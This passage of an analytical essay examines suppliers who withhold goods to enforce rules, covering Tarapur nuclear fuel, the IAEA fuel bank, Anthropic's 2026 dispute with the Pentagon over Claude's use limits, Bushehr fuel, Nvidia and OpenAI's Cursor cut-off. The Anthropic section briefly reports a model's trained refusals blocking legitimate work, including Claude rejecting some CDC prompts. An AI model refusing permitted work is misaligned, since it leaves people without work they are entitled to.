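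American policy may still have influenced other governments. The State Department's legal memorandum in the U.S. Senate hearings listed three other countries with fuel applications pending in September 1979: Argentina, South Africa and Spain. All three later accepted full-scope safeguards, but Spain did so after joining the European Community, and South Africa and Argentina did so during or after profound political change at home. South Africa had built six bombs in the meantime. These cases are compatible with Miller's argument that American sanctions deterred new programmes more than they stopped existing ones, but add little support to it.

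### Other buyers and the enrichment market

Every customer of the United States could see that Congress had added a condition to contracts already in force. Commissioner Richard Kennedy agreed in 1980 that the law left the Commission no choice, but he warned that such measures could drive countries to other suppliers or to enriching their own uranium. In 1978 the act had also briefly halted American fuel exports to the European Community, which had not yet agreed to renegotiate its cooperation agreement.

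At the start of the 1970s, the United States enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors outside the communist countries. By the mid-1980s its share had fallen to roughly half, and two European groups had taken much of the share it lost. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded Urenco, which enriched uranium in centrifuges. France led the other group, Eurodif, whose plant at Tricastin reached full capacity in 1982 and could supply about 90 large reactors. The Soviet Union also sold enrichment to western utilities.

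Tarapur is not to blame for this decline. The three governments signed the Urenco treaty in 1970, and France and its partners set up Eurodif in 1973, before India had tested a nuclear device. European governments wanted their own industry and disliked depending on a single foreign supplier. In 1974 the United States also stopped accepting new enrichment orders because it had already committed all its planned capacity. That probably alarmed utilities more than any non-proliferation law did, since it affected customers who had broken no rule. The 1978 act then confirmed that American supply could be uncertain for political reasons too.

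The American share went on falling. The last of the government's old enrichment plants closed in 2013, leaving a Urenco plant in New Mexico as the country's only large commercial one. By the early 2020s Russia had more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and American power companies were among its customers. When Congress banned Russian enriched uranium in 2024, it had to allow waivers for several years so that reactors would not run short.

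A rule can remain effective as one supplier's market share shrinks if its rivals impose the rule too. This was the purpose of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 decision to require full-scope safeguards. In the 1970s several important suppliers did not yet require them, so the United States enforced the stricter rule alone just as its customers were gaining alternatives.

### A reserve for buyers that follow the rules

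A buyer that fears a political cut-off has reason to build its own enrichment plant. That is bad for non-proliferation, because the same machines can enrich uranium further for bombs. The IAEA's fuel bank, a store of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen in Kazakhstan, is meant to remove that reason. Several governments, the European Union and an American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett paid for it. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019.

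A country can ask for this uranium only if a supply disruption affects one of its power stations and it cannot obtain fuel on the market or from another state. The country must have accepted full-scope safeguards, the IAEA must have found no diversion of nuclear material there, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. If the country qualifies, the IAEA's director general can release the uranium, and the supplier that caused the disruption cannot veto the release. The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the IAEA can replace the uranium.

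A buyer can therefore turn to the IAEA's bank if its supplier stops deliveries over a border dispute or a change of government, but not if the supplier stops them because the buyer has hidden nuclear material from inspectors. India would not have qualified in 1980, since it refused the safeguards that the bank requires.

Such a reserve can strengthen a safeguards condition. The hypothetical buyer with 200 days of stock would not pay $100 million to comply when it had a 30 percent chance of losing supply even if it did. A fuel bank that would supply it before its stock ran out, but only if it had complied, would give it more reason to comply.

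| | Without the bank | With the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if it breaks the rule | $180 million | $180 million |
| Expected loss if it obeys | $108 million | $0 |
| What it saves by obeying | $72 million | $180 million |

With the bank, the buyer does better to comply, even though the supplier's threat is the same, because the guarantee is conditional. The text of the 2007 agreement sets no comparable condition for India's lifetime fuel reserve.

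The bank also limits which rules a supplier can enforce. A country in good standing with the IAEA might break a supplier's separate condition, for instance by reprocessing fuel without consent. The supplier could stop deliveries, but the country might still qualify for fuel from the bank. Governments that want to enforce conditions beyond safeguards may see this as a loss.

The reserve is small, however. Ninety tonnes is about one full core for a large light-water reactor, or three of its usual reloads. It could help one country through a dispute but not a region through a general shortage. The bank also holds its uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a chemical compound that must be made into fuel assemblies before a reactor can use it. If the only company that makes the right assemblies has joined the cut-off, a buyer with enough enriched uranium may still have to shut down its reactor.

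## Preparing for a buyer that can strike back: Anthropic and the Pentagon

When India lost its American fuel, it bought from France. A government that buys from one of its own companies can respond more forcefully, because the company is subject to its laws. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, excluded the company from military work.

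### From the contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

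Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael over the winter and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic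 was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put national defence orders first.

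Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other. By invoking the Defense Production Act, the department would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while by designating the company it treated it as a danger. The threats still worked well together as bargaining tactics, because Anthropic stood to lose either its restrictions or its customer. The department never invoked the Act, so no court decided whether the government can use it to force a developer to drop a use restriction.

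### Whose rule it was

Anthropic wrote the two restrictions itself, and no regulation required them. If the department had ignored them, it would have broken a contract but not necessarily a law. The department held that the law should be the only limit. The dispute is therefore not strictly about regulatory compliance, but a supplier that enforced a statute against a government would face many of the same responses.

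Anthropic did not threaten to cut off the Pentagon either. It withheld permission for two uses of Claude, kept supplying it for all others, and offered to leave in an orderly way.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Since the department said it wanted neither forbidden use, the two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide the unclear cases later.

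Anthropic's first argument was that the model was unreliable. Language models make mistakes, and the risk grows when a model acts without supervision. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A developer usually knows its model's failures better than a customer does. This is a good argument for a limit that lapses once the model passes agreed tests, but not for a permanent one.

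Anthropic's second argument was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. American agencies have bought commercial data on people's movements without a warrant. Analysts could once study only a few people this way, but a model could combine such records for millions. "All lawful uses" might therefore permit what most people would call mass surveillance. The department's own weapons policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite that policy.

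The argument against such terms is that elected officials should decide how the military may lawfully act, because voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A military that buys software from dozens of companies also cannot easily fight while following a different set of rules from each. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is accurate, a commander could have had to wait for a supplier's answer during an operation.

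This seems to me a strong reason for a government to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic accepted it could do.

It is a weaker reason to punish a company for declining. Congress could settle the question by writing the two limits into law or rejecting them. Until it does, the limits apply only to the products of companies that choose to adopt them.

### The actions of 27 February and 3 March

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the department, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This was a secondary boycott, since it would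 have made other companies choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon even for work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

On 3 March Hegseth made determinations under two laws. Two days later the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work.

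The written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its lines. He also complained that the company had taken the dispute to the press and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify that operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

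On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because it had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The laws use similar words, but the differences between them proved decisive.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
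|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissenting) |
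| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, insisting on a contract clause does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, and that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it.

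Lin's most important finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about AI safety, which were protected speech. Both Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology while announcing its punishment. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. This is partly persuasive, since Hegseth's deadline concerned the contract and not the company's statements. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without the department recording any supply chain concern. The government also said it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February.

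Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, the secondary boycott and most agencies' orders to stop using Claude. She left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, started with the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant hostile conduct. Katsas read "manipulate" neutrally, as arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, Anthropic met the definition whatever its reasons, because it controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks.

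The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the act depends on a supplier's conduct rather than its motives. This makes sense for the buyer, because a model that stops working during an operation puts soldiers in the same danger whether the developer meant harm or acted on principle. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

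By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also relied on earlier refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved.

The weakness of this reading is its breadth. A drone maker that programs its aircraft to stay away from airports also deliberately limits its product. If that counts as manipulation, the definition excludes very little, and suppliers' main remaining protection is the secretary's judgment about which limits are dangerous. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise warns that the government could now use the act against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with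 its operational needs.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did" fall within it, but this must be a slip for "did not", since the majority held that it did. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the oral argument in May, while Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The case for a narrower definition is that Congress listed sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, all of which a supplier does without the customer's knowledge, whereas a buyer can read a published restriction before it signs.

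The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 act does not. That difference reconciles the two readings of the statutes, but it does not fully explain why Lin accepted the claim of retaliation and the D.C. Circuit rejected it, since both designations came from the same officials on the same day. The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin thought a chance to respond might have changed Hegseth's mind, while the majority considered any lack of notice harmless, according to the petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

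Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, asking for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force in the meantime.

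### Restrictions in the contract and in the model

The government's case combined two kinds of restriction that work differently, contract terms and the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. The two limits in dispute were contract terms, but Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit relied mainly on the trained refusals.

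| | Contract term | Refusal trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a forbidden use | Anthropic depends on the department or a leak | The model has to identify the use from the request |
| What happens next | Anthropic can protest, sue or stop supplying new versions | The task fails immediately |
| Likely mistake | A breach goes unnoticed | A permitted task fails |
| Making an exception | The parties agree on one | The developer supplies a different version |
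| The buyer's safeguard | It can negotiate the wording | It can test the model before deployment |

Training a model to refuse forbidden requests appeals to a supplier that cannot watch its customer, because the supplier then needs neither to detect violations nor to cut off access. But a request often contains too little information to determine whether the use is forbidden. A list of addresses looks much the same whether an analyst is tracking foreign agents or American protesters. Refusals also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work.

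Contract terms avoid such failures but are hard to enforce. Anthropic did not control the deployed model, so it could withhold only later versions, and it could sue only if it learned of a breach. Otherwise it had to trust the department to keep its promise.

Anthropic's inability to shut off its model became its best defence. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would shut the model off in the middle of an operation, and Lin rejected this largely because Anthropic had shown that it couldn't. A supplier that can stop a model has more control over a military customer, but it also gives the customer a better reason to call it a risk. Anthropic still lost in Washington, where its influence over training was enough to count as a risk.

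### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work earlier that week. Under Hegseth's January memo, any other replacement would normally have to accept that standard too.

The parts of its agreement that OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes and address surveillance and autonomous weapons largely by referring to existing law and department policy. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances.

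These terms went beyond a promise to obey the law, but the department can change any limit tied to its own policy by changing that policy. Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. OpenAI's technical controls may prove more useful than Anthropic's clause because the model stays in the cloud. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, safety software that OpenAI controls looks at least as much like manipulation as a contract term does, so OpenAI may be safe from designation mainly because the department trusts it.

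### What the dispute cost each side

No public evidence shows that the restrictions stopped any particular operation. The department denied wanting the forbidden uses, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. The restrictions kept Anthropic from authorising those uses. They may also have helped push OpenAI to add its surveillance clause, since the dispute had drawn attention to surveillance. But they did not keep the department from obtaining a capable model on broader terms.

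Anthropic risked losing much more than the July 2025 agreement. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

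These are the company's own estimates, and it had reason to make them large. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave that little weight, because by then her preliminary injunction of 26 March had suspended most of the measures. Her final ruling removed the boycott and the government-wide ban, which were probably the most expensive measures for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Anthropic excluded from the department's work and from work that contractors do for the department.

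Retaliation adds another cost to the supplier's calculation. If *r* is the probability that the buyer retaliates and *K* is the loss this would cause elsewhere in the supplier's business, the supplier enforces its rule only if

*q* × *F* + *G* > *L* + *C* + *R* + *r* × *K*.

If "multiple billions" means just $2 billion, even a 10 percent chance of retaliation would cost Anthropic $200 million on average, as much as the whole agreement could bring in. No regulator would have penalised Anthropic for giving way, so *q* × *F* was about zero. Its reason to hold out had to come from *G*, which includes its reputation, its employees' support and its leaders' convictions. AWS and Microsoft gave up little when they acted without a legal order, but Anthropic's case shows that a supplier will sometimes accept a large risk for its own rule, particularly if it sees the rule as part of its purpose.

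The department won, but the dispute hurt it too. It had to remove a model that had been in use for about two years and whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite." Trade associations told Lin that contractors had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced having to rebuild products that contained Claude. The replacement was also incomplete. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Parts of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology while government lawyers were defending the designation.

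### A buyer that can compel, exclude or replace

A supplier has little leverage over a buyer that can compel it to deliver, exclude it from other business or replace it. Parler could do none of these to AWS, and Israel had no power to bar Microsoft's other American customers from dealing with the company. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to deliver, excluded it from other business and already had replacements. Any one of these might have defeated Anthropic's terms.

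Of the ways the buyer can strike back, replacing the supplier is the hardest to prevent through contract terms. As with chip exports, preventing it takes a rule that binds every supplier. If Congress banned the two uses, the phrase "all lawful uses" would exclude them in every contract.

A supplier can do more about exclusion. Before signing, it should estimate how much of its revenue depends on the buyer, including sales to the buyer's contractors, who may drop the supplier to protect their own contracts. It should also expect to carry losses while it waits for a court to rule. Lin suspended the measures in her case 27 days after Trump's order, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and it did not decide the case until September. In refusing, the court weighed the harm to Anthropic, which it called a "relatively contained risk" to one company, against having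 judges manage military technology during a war.

No contract can take away a government's statutory power to compel deliveries or exclude a supplier, but a better contract might give the government less reason to use that power. The parties could agree on emergency exceptions in advance, so that no commander has to call the supplier. A limit imposed because the model is unreliable could expire when the model passes a test that both sides accept, and an independent official with the right clearance could decide disputed cases. The contract could also require both sides to help with an orderly move to another supplier if they cannot agree. Amodei offered that help several times during the talks, but the officials wanted Claude without the restrictions.

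## Telling enforcement from commercial self-interest

Anthropic lost a large customer by keeping its two restrictions, so it is hard to argue that it refused the Pentagon for profit. Most refusals are harder to interpret, because a supplier that accuses a customer of breaking a rule may also want a higher price, a weaker competitor or more control over its market. Outsiders rarely see the internal messages that would show the supplier's motive, so they have to judge it from what the supplier did.

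### Five tests

Five questions help to separate enforcement from self-interest:

- Breach: was there a stated rule, and did the buyer break it?
- Cure: does supply resume when the buyer corrects the breach?
- Equal treatment: does the supplier treat other customers' similar breaches alike?
- Cost: did the supplier lose by refusing, or did it gain a better price, a market or the removal of a rival?
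- Legal pressure: would the supplier have acted if no law penalised it for continuing?

If a supplier cites a written term and a particular act, outsiders can check its claim. When BIS cut off ZTE, it cited two letters and the bonuses that contradicted them. A supplier that acts because it expects a breach offers weaker evidence, but it may have good reason not to wait if the breach would be irreversible.

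A supplier that withholds an input only to enforce a rule should resume deliveries once the buyer complies, because it still wants the sale. If it then asks for something unrelated to the breach, such as a higher price, enforcing the rule was probably not its main concern. The supplier's motive is harder to judge when the two sides settle several disputes at once in a confidential contract.

Checking whether a supplier treats customers equally requires a comparable customer. Parler complained that AWS had suspended it while Twitter carried similar posts, but AWS did not host Twitter's feed, so it could not have taken the feed down. Suppliers also keep most customers' breaches confidential, which makes equal treatment the hardest of the five questions to answer from public evidence.

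A refusal to supply is more convincing as enforcement if it loses the supplier money overall, after counting any later gains. A software company that stops supplying a rival's product loses that income immediately but may gain it back when the rival's users switch to its own product.

Asking whether a supplier acted under legal pressure mainly helps identify who is doing the enforcing. Nvidia halted shipments in November 2026 after a new licence requirement, so the government was enforcing its rule through Nvidia, and shipments might resume if the rule lapsed. A supplier that acts without legal pressure must have some other motive, which could be principle or profit.

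### Self-interested threats that still work

Many suppliers have both motives. A chip maker may want to stop smuggling and also be glad to learn more about its customers' business. A buyer deciding whether to comply needs to know how much complying would reduce its risk of losing supply, not which motive is stronger.

The table compares three suppliers to the hypothetical buyer with 200 days of stock, which would lose $360 million in a cut-off and could comply for $100 million. One supplier acts only on breaches, and the other two would also profit from cutting the buyer off.

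| | Acts only on breaches | Profits from a cut-off, but usually wants an excuse | Will probably cut off supply anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-off if the buyer breaks the rule | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a cut-off if it obeys | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Expected saving from obeying | $180 million | $180 million | $0 |
| Does the buyer comply? | Yes | Yes | No |

The supplier that usually wants an excuse to cut off supply gets as much compliance as the one that acts only on breaches. Its threat may even be easier to believe, because it usually wants to carry it out. But its customer has a 40 percent chance of losing supply even after paying to comply, and so has a strong reason to find another source. Once the customer has another source, neither supplier's threat will work. A self-interested supplier can therefore enforce a rule, but probably not for long.

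### Fuel for Bushehr, 2006–2008

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish a nuclear power station at Bushehr, Iran, that a German company had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. Iran was also building centrifuges to enrich its own uranium. In September 2006, Russia and Iran agreed that the Russian contractor, Atomstroyexport, would deliver Bushehr's first fuel in March 2007, but it arrived nine months late.

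In February 2007, Russian officials gave nonpayment as their reason, saying Iran had not made its monthly payments of $25 million since mid-January. Iran replied that it had paid on time. Reports also mentioned a dispute over Iran's wish to pay in euros instead of dollars.

The New York Times gave a different explanation in March. Citing European, American and Iranian officials, it reported that Igor Ivanov, secretary of Russia's Security Council, had told an Iranian negotiator that Russia would withhold the fuel unless Iran suspended enrichment. The United Nations Security Council was demanding the same suspension. Russia denied giving Iran an ultimatum.

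| Date | United Nations | Payments | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Resolution 1696 demands that Iran suspend enrichment by 31 August | | |
| September 2006 | | | The two sides agree on delivery in March 2007 |
| December 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes sanctions but exempts fuel for reactors like Bushehr | | |
| February 2007 | | Russia says payments have stopped; Iran denies it | |
| March 2007 | Resolution 1747 adds sanctions | The dispute continues | Atomstroyexport says it will not deliver that month |
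| December 2007 | | Atomstroyexport announces on the 13th that the disagreements are over | The first shipment arrives on the 16th |
| January 2008 | | | The last of eight shipments arrives, making about 82 tonnes |
| March 2008 | Resolution 1803 adds sanctions | | All the fuel is already in Iran |

Russia's delay in delivering the fuel began between two sanctions resolutions, both of which it voted for, so the start of the delay fits either enforcement or a payment dispute. The end fits the payment dispute better, because the fuel arrived three days after the contractor announced a settlement. If Russia was waiting for Iran to halt enrichment, it delivered the fuel without getting that. Iran had not suspended enrichment, and the number of centrifuges installed at its Natanz plant had grown from a few hundred in February 2007 to about 3,000 by November.

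Russia may also have dropped a political condition that was not working. On 3 December 2007 the United States published an intelligence estimate concluding that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003, which made it easier for Russia to defend the delivery. But IAEA inspectors had begun sealing the fuel at a Russian factory in late November, so Russia was preparing to ship it before the estimate came out.

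The payment explanation also has a weakness. Iran was earning record sums from oil, and $25 million a month was little for a government that badly wanted the reactor. A real but minor quarrel over payments could have given Russia a pretext to delay fuel that, for political reasons, it did not want to deliver. It would also have let Russia pressure Iran without publicly breaking its contract or admitting that it was acting on Washington's behalf.

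Russia also had a commercial interest in whether Iran enriched its own uranium. It had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil, and it would lose future fuel sales if Iran learned to supply itself. When the fuel arrived, the Russian foreign ministry argued that Iran no longer needed its own enrichment. Discouraging Iranian enrichment served both non-proliferation and Russia's export business, so it is impossible to tell from the policy alone which mattered more.

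Iran lost little electricity to the delay, because the power station was far from finished. It first supplied the grid in September 2011, more than three years after the last fuel shipment. If Russia was trying to enforce the Security Council's demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, the delay also gave Iran an argument for defying it. Iranian officials cited the late fuel as proof that their country could not rely on foreigners and needed to enrich uranium itself.

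### Nvidia's approval of cloud customers

In July 2026 Nvidia introduced a programme called the AI Compute Partnership to help cloud companies finance new data centres. Nvidia promises to rent part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does, and guarantees the operator a minimum revenue, which makes lenders more willing to fund construction. In return Nvidia receives a share of the revenue above the minimum, as well as the price of the chips. By 26 July it had made commitments of $36 billion, typically for six years.

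Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the disputed terms. Nvidia reportedly told some participants that they could lease its chips only to customers it had approved. It also preferred to divide capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most of it. Some operators objected that they should choose their own customers. According to the newspaper, Nvidia then paused some deals, partly because of these objections and partly because people inside the company worried about antitrust scrutiny.

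Nvidia denied having paused the programme. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve". This is consistent with the report, which was only that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Nvidia wanted to approve customers.

Approving customers could support export controls, because a chip maker that checks who will use a data centre is doing the kind of know-your-customer check that regulators want.

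Nvidia's reported preference for smaller customers is harder to explain as a concern about smuggling. A large, well-known American company is easier to check than ten start-ups, so a supplier worried about smuggling should usually prefer it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer smaller customers. Several of the largest buyers of computing power design their own AI chips, and a market with many medium-sized customers would leave Nvidia less dependent on those buyers.

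There is also an innocent commercial explanation. Suppose Nvidia guarantees a data centre $100 million a year and receives a fifth of any revenue above that. Nvidia earns $10 million if the tenants pay $150 million, but owes $30 million if they pay only $70 million. Anyone who guarantees the rent wants a say in choosing the tenants, and spreading the space among several limits the damage if one goes bankrupt. A bank might ask for similar terms without intending to enforce a rule or harm a rival.

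Nobody has reported which customers Nvidia refused, if any, or what standard it applied. The published facts therefore show that Nvidia tried to control who uses the chips, but not that it enforced a rule by withholding them. Its later demand that foreign neoclouds install its location software is easier to recognise as enforcement, because the demand is the same for all of them. Nvidia could make customer approval look equally neutral by publishing its criteria and letting refused customers appeal.

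### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular program for writing software with AI. Its users can choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the competing Grok models. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

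OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI decided to pull its models from Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It says two companies that now belong to SpaceX had already violated agreements with OpenAI. Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of any breach.

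OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after the customer's ownership changed. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but said it would not supply new models, including Astra, its most capable, during the notice period.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) also reports that Cursor had offered Grok 4.5 on every plan since July. Cursor could evidently have survived the loss, although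 some of its users would have missed their preferred model.

The cut-off did not happen. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the program Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the program and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the agreement also strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible.

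This outcome fits enforcement reasonably well. OpenAI named a risk, threatened to leave, and stayed once it obtained protection against that risk. The change-of-control clause helps explain why it acted before Cursor had broken any rule. If OpenAI had waited for a breach, it might have lost its right to cancel over the change of control. A drafter can avoid forcing this choice by letting the supplier demand assurances from a new owner and cancel only if the owner refuses.

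But OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, which competes with Cursor. The research firm IDC (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI and SpaceX compete in AI models too, and Musk had spent two years suing OpenAI before losing in May. These interests would have given OpenAI a reason to withdraw even if it trusted SpaceX completely.

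OpenAI's own exceptions weaken its argument about trust. Developers could have kept using its models in Cursor through their own accounts, at standard prices, and the outputs would still have appeared in a program that SpaceX owned. OpenAI could answer that separate accounts let it monitor and suspend individual users, whereas a single contract for all of Cursor's users left more supervision to SpaceX. That would be a reasonable distinction, but OpenAI did not make it in its public statement.

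The terms of the December agreement would settle much of this, but neither company has published them. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report, notes that the financial terms were not disclosed. OpenAI was mainly enforcing its terms if SpaceX accepted audits and a ban on distillation at the old price, and mainly bargaining if the main change was that SpaceX would pay more. Clubic repeats guesses from the technology site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted revenue before going public, but nothing confirms them.

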